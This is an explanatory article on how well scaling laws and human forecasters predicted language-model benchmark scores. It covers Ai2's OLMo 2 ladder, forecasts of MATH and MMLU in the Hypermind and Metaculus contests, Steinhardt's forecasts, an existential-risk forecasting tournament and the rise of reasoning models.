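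The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under 1% of the compute of the two target models combined. Its largest run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the predictions had to extrapolate to roughly 80 times as much compute for the 7B model and 200 times as much for the 13B.

Meta had predicted task loss from compute alone. That works less well for models like OLMo 2, which developers train on far more text than is optimal for their size because small models are cheaper to run. Two models can use the same compute, one of them larger and the other trained for longer, and end with different losses. Bhagia and colleagues therefore used the formula

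L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as it sees more text, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For the conversion to accuracy they fitted a sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of the ladder models saved during training.

Bhagia and colleagues used ranked classification instead of the usual multiple-choice format, in which the prompt lists the options labelled A to D and the model answers with a letter. In ranked classification, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester calculates the model's loss on the text of each option. The option with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer. Small models already do better than chance in this format.

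The table lists the errors in percentage points, with the least noisy tasks first. Noise here is the standard deviation of the task loss over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model.

| Task | Questions | Noise in task loss | Error, 7B | Error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing a description of an everyday scene) | 10,042 | 0.0007 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 0.0019 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
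| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 0.0024 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.0026 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 0.0037 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 2,376 | 0.0045 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | 500 | 0.0047 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 1,221 | 0.0056 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The predictions for the four least noisy tasks were within about two points of the actual accuracy for both models. The errors were slightly more than three points on CommonsenseQA, up to five on OpenBookQA, and eight to eleven on the two ARC tests.

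Bhagia and colleagues later used the same ladder for OLMo 2 32B, which took 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The ladder used 0.45% as much compute, and the forecasts extrapolated across an almost 600-fold increase in compute. Errors grew overall, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within three points. The researchers do not list MMLU among these, although it had been their most accurate forecast for the 13B model.

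### Why the ARC forecasts missed

Ai2's worst forecast was for ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta's forecast succeeded. The ladder predicted about 51% for the 7B model, which scored about 62%.

The models' positions on the S-curve explain part of the contrast. Ai2's fitted curve for ARC Challenge is

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.78/(1 + e^(−5.91(L − 0.71)))

where L is the task loss. Lowering L from 0.8 to 0.7 raises accuracy from 51% to 62%. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2, an equal drop, raises accuracy only from 94% to 96%. The OLMo 2 models were on the steep part, where a modest error in the loss becomes a large error in the score. Llama 3 405B scored 96.9% after post-training and was probably close to the top before it, so Meta could have misjudged the loss considerably and still predicted the accuracy well.

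The ladder's loss forecasts for ARC were also poor. For the 7B model, they were too high by 7% on ARC Challenge and 13% on ARC Easy. On ARC Easy, the fit set the minimum loss, E, too high. Its published value is 0.56, which the accuracy curve converts to 79%. Under the formulas, no model of this kind could score above 79%, whatever its size or amount of training text, but the 7B model scored about 85%. The constant c in OpenAI's loss formula could be set too high in the same way. The 7B and 13B forecasts came from the same fitted curves, so their similar errors count as a single mistake.

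Bhagia and colleagues attribute the failures largely to noise. Noise does make a minimum hard to locate, because when the small models' losses fluctuate between checkpoints, a curve that flattens early can fit them about as well as one that keeps falling. Across ten tasks, including two they had left out of the main results as too noisy, they found a correlation of 0.82 between the noise in the task loss and the error in converting loss to accuracy for the 7B model.

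That correlation depends heavily on one of the omitted tasks, Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. Its noise and conversion error were both by far the largest. The published figures for the other nine tasks give a correlation of only about 0.33.

A larger study supports the explanation better. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B on 30 benchmarks and measured how much each score varied over the last 30 checkpoints of its training. This variation, or noise, had a correlation of 0.65 with the forecast error, so it accounted for a little over 40% of the differences in error between benchmarks. They argue that noise also limits how accurate any forecast can be. A forecast that lands within a tenth of a point is lucky if the score moves by a point between consecutive checkpoints.

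Scores on small benchmarks are noisier. On OpenBookQA, changing the answers to five questions can move the score by a point, while on MMLU it takes 140. Heineman and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging results from several checkpoints and dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. They also found that measures based on the model's probabilities, such as perplexity, tend to be less noisy than accuracy.

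Noise explains only part of the error, because changing the intermediate measure made the ARC forecasts much more accurate. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with loss on ordinary web text, the error for the 7B model fell from 10.4 points to 0.9 on ARC Challenge and from 8.0 to 1.0 on ARC Easy, but it rose from 1.2 to 3.7 on HellaSwag.

They also tried a measure that takes the wrong options into account, which Schaeffer and colleagues had identified as missing from forecasts of multiple-choice scores. This improved the conversion to accuracy on average but made the complete forecast much worse on some tasks. On MMLU, the error for the 7B model rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points. The new measure varies so little between weak and strong models that small errors in predicting it cause large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a drop from 0.69 to 0.65 corresponds to a rise from chance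 to 83% accuracy.

For most tasks, at least one version of the method predicted the results well, but Ai2 learned which one by comparing the forecasts with the results. The ladder is therefore closer to a backtest than to a registered forecast. A team that had to choose one version beforehand could easily have picked a worse one for the benchmark it cared about.

### How often a simple curve fits

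Ai2 chose eight tasks and left out two noisy ones, so its results do not show how often the approach would work on benchmarks in general. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined that question using 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), performance followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the models' pretraining loss.

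Scores on the other 28 tasks did not improve steadily as models got larger. On some, scores fell, or rose and then fell. On others, they were too noisy to follow a line, or showed no trend. On the rest, they stayed flat and then rose suddenly, which the researchers call breakthrough scaling.

The 39% figure is a harsh estimate, because Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular, while Meta and Ai2 used sigmoids to handle that shape. But a sigmoid helps only if some of the small models have already reached the rise. If they are all on the flat part, many S-curves fit them equally well and predict very different scores for the large model.

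Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Working at Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and skipped the intermediate loss altogether. Their formula is

−log(Q) = A/Cᵅ

where C is training compute and Q is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. This closely resembles OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems, while the Apple team took the logarithm of the benchmark's overall score.

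They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, with errors of 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, 1.7 on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with more than 6% for two-step forecasts. The two-step curves sometimes fitted the small models better but still predicted the large ones worse, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted accuracy.

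Ai2 had found the opposite. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. Differences between the two experiments could explain this. Ai2's single-step formula had seven adjustable constants and only 16 finished models to fit them to, and its targets used 80 to 200 times as much compute as the largest of those models. The Apple formula had two constants, many more runs, a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, and much closer targets. The results are good evidence that simple formulas work for short extrapolations, but not that the loss step can be skipped for extrapolations as long as Meta's.

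### How far a forecast can reach

Few studies deliberately vary how far they extrapolate. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, for tasks where the model has to write out a solution. They used Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters with many saved checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, taking many samples per problem.

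The target was the largest Pythia model at the end of its training, at 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. The researchers held out the checkpoints that used the most compute, fitted a power law for the negative logarithm of the pass rate to the rest, and predicted the target's pass rate. They repeated this several times, raising the compute limit for checkpoints in the fit each time. On GSM8K, forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When they counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the factor was about 30.

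Even the reliable forecasts had errors of around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. An error of this size means a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7% if the true pass rate is 5%, and about 57% or 63% if it is 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted pass rates from the probability that each model gave to a correct written solution. The constants in this formula barely changed even when the fit left out everything within five orders of magnitude of the target, which suggests a very stable relationship. This did not make the forecasts much more accurate, though. A developer would also need to forecast the probability that the large model will give to those solutions.

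Predictions from the OLMo 2 ladder of small models also became less accurate as the compute gap to the target model grew. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the 7B model's to 0.1%, the relative error of the MMLU prediction rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder reduced the error more than training the existing ones for longer.

A limit of 100 would rule out the much longer extrapolations by Meta and OpenAI. The limit comes from one family of fairly weak models, so it is not a general law, but one successful long extrapolation, on a single benchmark chosen by the developer, does not refute it.

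In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to get more information out of early results. They gave a model solutions written by an expert and recorded its predictions at every token, including, for example, whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare ones more weight, to produce 80 candidate metrics. For each benchmark, they picked the metric whose early trend best predicted its own later values.

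In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the method used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. Its average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute.

| Task | Proxy metric | General loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
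| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The proxy metrics gave the best predictions on only five of the ten tasks, but they avoided very large errors. Patel and colleagues call them comparable to the other methods on the other five. That is fair for Social IQa, PIQA and BoolQ, but not for ARC Easy or OpenBookQA, where the best alternative was almost exactly right.

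This is also an easier problem than Meta's or Ai2's, because the forecast is for a later stage of the same training run. The model size stays the same, so the forecast doesn't test whether the trend continues in a larger model. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not try to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks.

### Tasks that small models cannot do

Fitting a curve requires small models that do better than chance. The Apple team fitted its formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too erratic. Ai2 used ranked classification for the same purpose, so it forecast accuracy in that format rather than in the lettered format that benchmark tables for large models usually use for MMLU. The ladder models did no better than chance in the lettered format.

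Bhagia and colleagues could forecast the lettered score only by using early checkpoints of the target models. Accuracy on every task rose sharply at about the same time, around step 70,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 for the 13B, and no sigmoid fitted the whole path. Using only checkpoints from after the jump, they predicted the final MMLU scores within half a point, but by then they had used about half of the 7B model's training compute and a quarter of the 13B's. Someone with only the ladder could not have predicted when the jump would come.

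To get around this problem, *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups benchmark questions by how performance on them changes with scale, forecasts performance on the groups that improve steadily, and uses those forecasts to estimate the full score. It reports an average error of 1.55% across eight benchmarks for a 70-billion-parameter model. Unlike OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, the estimate includes the difficult questions, but it assumes that their relationship to the easier ones will stay the same.

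*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) instead makes the benchmark easier by adding hints to the problems, so that small models get some of them right. It fits a curve to both training compute and the amount of help, then extends the curve to a large model with no hints. The paper applies this method to families of open models on GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. It concentrates on cases where at least one model in a family scores zero without hints, because an ordinary fit fails there. The method assumes that a model's progress with hints is evidence of its progress without them, which could be false if the hints supply the step that small models cannot do.

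### What has to stay the same

All of these forecasts assume that the large model differs from the small ones mainly in scale. Of the other possible differences, the content of the training data matters most. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on general web text alone, the curves still fitted general knowledge results well, but accuracy on code and mathematics fell to chance.

Seemingly minor choices can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had studied, and the trends differed on three. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in one group's results but improved smoothly in the other's. The first group used fewer answer options, among other differences. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

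Improvements to the training recipe also don't always carry over to larger models. When Meta finished training an 8B Llama 3 model on practice problems from GSM8K and MATH, its scores on those benchmarks rose by 24.0% and 6.4%. The same treatment made a negligible difference to the 405B model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Adding the 8B model's gains to a forecast for the 405B model would have made the forecast too high. These forecasting methods predict a model's score after pretraining, so they leave out whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

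### Forecasts published since Llama 3

Marin, a project that builds language models in the open, trained its Delphi models with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance, based on runs with 300 times less compute, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

Marin also forecast MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores with a two-step method like Meta's, predicting probabilities from compute and then converting them into scores with a sigmoid fitted to other developers' models. The model card explains that the scores stay close to chance below about 10²¹ FLOP even as the probabilities improve smoothly. It gives an error only for the loss forecast, not for the three benchmarks.

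The team's next registered forecast was for loss alone. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a model with 129 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them for each token. Before the run began, Marin predicted a loss of 2.252. The model finished with a lower loss, so it did better than the forecast.

No frontier developer appears to have published both a benchmark forecast and its outcome since Meta did. Some open projects report their forecast errors, but they work at a much smaller scale. OLMo 2 32B, the largest model in Ai2's tests, was trained with about 3% of the compute used for Llama 3 405B.

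## MATH and MMLU: the forecasts of 2021 and 2022

Forecasters outside the AI companies usually predict the best score that any model will reach by a given date, so they also have to guess what researchers will invent by then. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest to see how well professional forecasters could do this. His group had helped create both MATH and MMLU.

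### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognize actions in short videos, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model can still classify small photographs after an attacker has altered the pixels to mislead it.

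| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. The other two results were in less likely parts of the distributions but not surprising. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that the one measure of robustness had improved more slowly than expected while the other three measures had improved faster. However, a four-point shortfall on one image benchmark is weak evidence about safety research in general.

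The forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, which was fairly steady. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% in 2020 with a few examples in the prompt. Gopher, a DeepMind model, reached 60.0% in December 2021, passing the forecast for June 2022 six months early. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size but trained on much more text, reached 67.5% in March 2022.

Progress on MATH came all at once when Google published its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. A day earlier, the published record was still 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too optimistic. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

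The size of the 2022 miss was therefore partly due to luck, but the forecasts for later years were also far too low. The forecasters expected about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva's 2022 result came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected so much, and wrote that 80% by about 2028, which would be consistent with their trend, seemed wild to him. The record was 94.8% on 1 January 2025, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus.

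### How Minerva reached 50%

Minerva began as PaLM, Google's general language model, which came in three sizes. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained it further on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics, as they describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They kept the formulas intact, whereas earlier collections of web text had often lost them when software stripped out the page formatting.

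For each MATH problem, the team gave the model four worked examples, and the model wrote out a solution step by step before giving its answer. The team sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
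| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Further training on mathematical text added about 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting added another 17. With voting, the smallest Minerva scored almost three times as high as a PaLM model more than 60 times its size. The new text was only about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data, and the largest model didn't train on all of it.

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but out of 64 attempts, about 19 will give the correct answer and at most about six will give the most common wrong one, so the correct answer nearly always wins the vote. If one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, voting makes the result worse than a single attempt, because that answer usually wins.

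Voting works well with step-by-step solutions because different methods can lead to the same correct answer. It adds little when a model states its answer immediately, because the most common answer will usually be the one the model would have given anyway. The published scores don't isolate the effect of writing the steps, because the table has no row for Minerva without them.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorized the benchmark. They searched the training pages for the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had answered correctly with the most confidence, and found none of them. They then changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems it had solved, and accuracy was not clearly lower on the new versions. They also read a sample of its correct answers and estimated that about 8% rested on faulty reasoning. The checks were small, but they make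 it unlikely that memorization explains a rise of more than 40 points.

### Why the trend line pointed elsewhere

The forecasters had very little to extrapolate from. The best score, 6.9%, was still the one reported in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), so there was no trend over time. The paper did show a trend over model size, but a discouraging one.

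A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% on MATH, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. The fifteenfold increase in size added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33 points needed to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, to about 10³⁵ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called a model of that size impractical and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

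PaLM's score rose faster than this with size, by about four points for each tenfold increase. Even at that rate, the 540-billion-parameter model would have needed to be about ten billion times larger to match Minerva. So Hendrycks and colleagues were right that simply enlarging the models of the time would not solve MATH. Researchers found a better method in about 15 months, and no one could have predicted that timing from a trend over model size.

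The early evidence on step-by-step solutions was misleading. When Hendrycks and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write out its work, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suggested that an error in one step threw off later steps, and that the technique might help once models made fewer errors. That turned out to be a good guess, but a forecaster who looked only at the measurements would have expected writing out steps to lower scores. Minerva built on work on step-by-step prompting and majority voting that came out in 2022, after the contest stopped taking forecasts at the end of September 2021.

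The original MATH paper contained one strong clue that mathematical training data might matter far more than size, as it later did for Minerva. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained the smallest GPT-2 on millions of practice problems, and it did slightly better than a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but hadn't been trained on them. Both scores were only about 5%, so the comparison was easy to overlook.

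Forecasters could also have looked at what usually happens after researchers publish a hard new benchmark. A reader of Steinhardt's results gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader argued that forecasts should be much wider for benchmarks few people have tried, and that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance. The reader admitted that this was hindsight, but the advice is still good because forecasters can follow it without knowing which method will work.

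### Were the forecasters or the interface at fault?

The contest itself may explain part of the error. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four dates, or an average of about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's interface also capped the standard deviation on some questions, so participants could not always enter a distribution as wide as they wanted. And perhaps people who were good at forecasting elections and wars knew too little about machine learning.

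Steinhardt had another forecast that was useful for assessing all three objections. He had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Their tool put no limit on the width of the distribution. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher, and presumably a far smaller chance that any model would reach 50.3% in 2022.

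The forecaster Eli Lifland, who had published his own predictions for the contest questions, also doubted that the cap explained the MATH miss. He had not reached the limit on that question. With complete freedom he would have given high scores more weight, but he thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he saw about a 40% chance that a freer interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The interface may therefore partly explain the MMLU miss, but the MATH miss happened despite better pay, better tools and more interest in AI.

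Machine learning researchers probably expected even less. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But hardly any researchers had registered a forecast, so this comparison relies on Steinhardt's impressions.

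### The second round

Steinhardt responded by making his own forecasts. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group collecting arguments about what the best MATH and MMLU scores would be on 30 June 2023, and published the reasoning and the forecast distributions as *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022).

For MATH, he began with the historical rate of improvement, about 2.9 points a month since the dataset came out. Another year at that pace would give 85%. On other benchmarks, though, a large early jump had usually led to slower progress, so he assumed 60% of the earlier rate and got 71%.

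He then listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each might add. This gave a median gain of 21 points, which again put the forecast at 71%. He also allowed for the chance that a year would bring neither a record-setting language model nor a paper aimed specifically at mathematics. About 1.7 record-setting language models had come out each year, and if such releases arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is 18%. He guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for the mathematics papers, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of getting neither would be 6%. He doubled this to 12% because the two were probably related and because the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

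Steinhardt raised his final median slightly, to 73%, because the crowd on Metaculus was at 74%. His 10th percentile was 55% and his 90th 90%. The result was 69.6%, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI achieved with a version of GPT-4. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) placed this at the 41st percentile of his distribution and reviewed the list to see whether he had been right for the right reasons.

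| Source of improvement on MATH | Forecast, in points | Later estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among sampled answers | 8, possibly 25 | None that counted |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2 | 5 |
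| More general training text | Not on the list | 2 |

The later estimates are Steinhardt's guesses. They add up to 18 points, while the actual rise was 19.3.

He forgot to include the gain from more general training text. When he estimated the gain from a larger model, he kept the amount of data fixed, although developers usually increase both together. He also did not consider that a new model could be worse than its predecessor in some respect. OpenAI trained its model on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text at this stage, compared with 26 billion for the largest Minerva, so the factor he had expected to add five points probably subtracted one.

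Several items on the list were therefore far off, but the total was close. The main advantage of listing sources separately is that some contribute less than expected and others more, so the errors partly cancel. Making the list also kept Steinhardt from treating the Minerva result as a limit. Lewkowycz and colleagues had estimated that, with 256 attempts per problem, the 62-billion-parameter model produced at least one correct, properly reasoned answer for 68% or more of the problems, while voting picked out the correct answer on only 43%. Much of the next year's improvement could therefore come from choosing better among answers that models were already producing.

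Lightman and colleagues found a better way to choose, which added about ten points. Steinhardt did not count it because their training used data that the contest rules excluded. Counting it would have brought the result close to 80%, still below his 80th percentile of 84%.

Soon after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether it should count. One argued that many competition problems become much easier if a program can try a thousand possibilities, and that the people tested for comparison had not been allowed calculators. Others thought a ban on tools was artificial. Depending on the rules, the best score in the summer of 2023 was about 70%, 80% or 84%, a wider spread than the error in Steinhardt's forecast.

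### MMLU, Metaculus and Hypermind

Steinhardt started his MMLU forecast from two existing models. Chinchilla had the highest overall score, 67.5%, but scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a model with the strengths of both would score 6.7 points higher than Chinchilla overall (20.1 × 19/57), or 74.2%. Steinhardt thought somebody would probably build such a model within the year. He estimated about 79% after adding other likely improvements, and 85% by extending the historical trend, slowed by a quarter. His median forecast was 82%.

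GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th percentile of his forecast. He had correctly expected the gain to come from general improvements in language models instead of work aimed at the benchmark, but had slightly underestimated the effect of scale. The score was close to the 89.8% that the MMLU paper estimated for experts answering questions in their own fields.

Metaculus users gave distributions much like Steinhardt's but expected slightly more progress. He judged their forecasts a little more accurate overall, because he had underestimated progress on MMLU by more than he had overestimated it on MATH.

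The Hypermind forecasters did worst, although they could revise their forecasts until 14 August 2022, four weeks after Steinhardt published his. Their MATH median of 64.1% was reasonable, and Steinhardt thought their MATH forecast was better than his because its distribution was narrower and still included the result. But their MMLU median was 72.5%, lower than a simple combination of Chinchilla and Minerva would have scored, and GPT-4's result was far outside their distribution. They had also badly underestimated MMLU the year before.

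One participant in the contest suggested that Hypermind's traders might know less about AI, and that the site's display of the current record beside each question could have pulled uninformed guesses down towards it. The participant also wondered whether some forecasts were left over from 2021. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations.

The same person had chosen not to forecast on the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Hypermind closed its questions the month GPT-4 finished training. The public forecasters were therefore partly guessing the score of a model that already existed, and a few people could have looked up the answer.

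Two good forecasts don't prove that Steinhardt or Metaculus is well calibrated, especially since the same model set both records. Steinhardt and Metaculus also had an easier task than the forecasters of 2021. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened four days after Minerva came out, when the new score and the methods behind it were already public.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

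A larger comparison of experts and superforecasters was already under way. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate. The organizers wanted to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with particular views about long-term risks.

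Participants in the tournament forecast the best scores in 2024 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of answering questions about long texts. The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH had a 95th percentile of 55%. Minerva had just passed 50% or was about to, so they gave almost no chance to even modest further progress over two years. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, while the experts may simply have heard about it in time. By the final stage in October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts considerably. At least one participant cited the failure of the Hypermind contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

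Both groups still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These figures are most naturally read as the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. On that reading, no single figure shows that a forecast was badly wrong. The experts' forecasts look only mildly pessimistic, and even where the superforecasters gave 7.2%, the actual score would fall just inside their 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. But all six figures are below 50%, and the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts on every benchmark. They were also further off on the olympiad question,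 giving a gold medal by July 2025 a 2.3% chance, compared with the experts' 8.6%. Better language models raise all of these scores, though, so the four results amount to roughly one shared underestimate.

The participants may have missed the main cause of the improvement, which may have been increased spending on larger models. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The newsletter itself forecast in 2023 that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who expect developers to spend little on larger models will also tend to expect slow progress on benchmarks.

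Some forecasts were too optimistic. The Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022) covered the harder part of QuALITY under a different scoring rule. The crowd forecast was 80.6 and the result was 69.7. The tournament's participants also overestimated progress in carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Predicting faster progress for every technology would have improved the tournament's AI forecasts but made its carbon capture forecasts worse.

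By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, most of them on subjects other than AI benchmarks. Experts had been more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the trend method.

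The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The results on MATH and MMLU fit that explanation. By mid-2022, there were about two years of MMLU scores. Continuing their average rise of 1.2 points a month would have given about 82% for June 2023, the same as Steinhardt's median and much better than Hypermind's. On MATH, the same method would have given almost no progress if applied before Minerva. Applied just after Minerva, it would have given 85%, about 15 points too high.

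## Reasoning models: the jump of late 2024

OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024 and o3 on 20 December. Most of their gains came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering, two sources of progress that earlier trends barely reflected. The results for o3 surprised even people who had built the tests.

### How o1 and o3 improved

The reinforcement learning works best on problems where a program can check the model's work, by comparing the answer with a known one or running the code against tests. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives few details, but reports that o1 learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and abandon approaches that weren't working.

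The other driver is test-time compute. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a tester can also collect many attempts and choose among them. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with majority voting over 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers.

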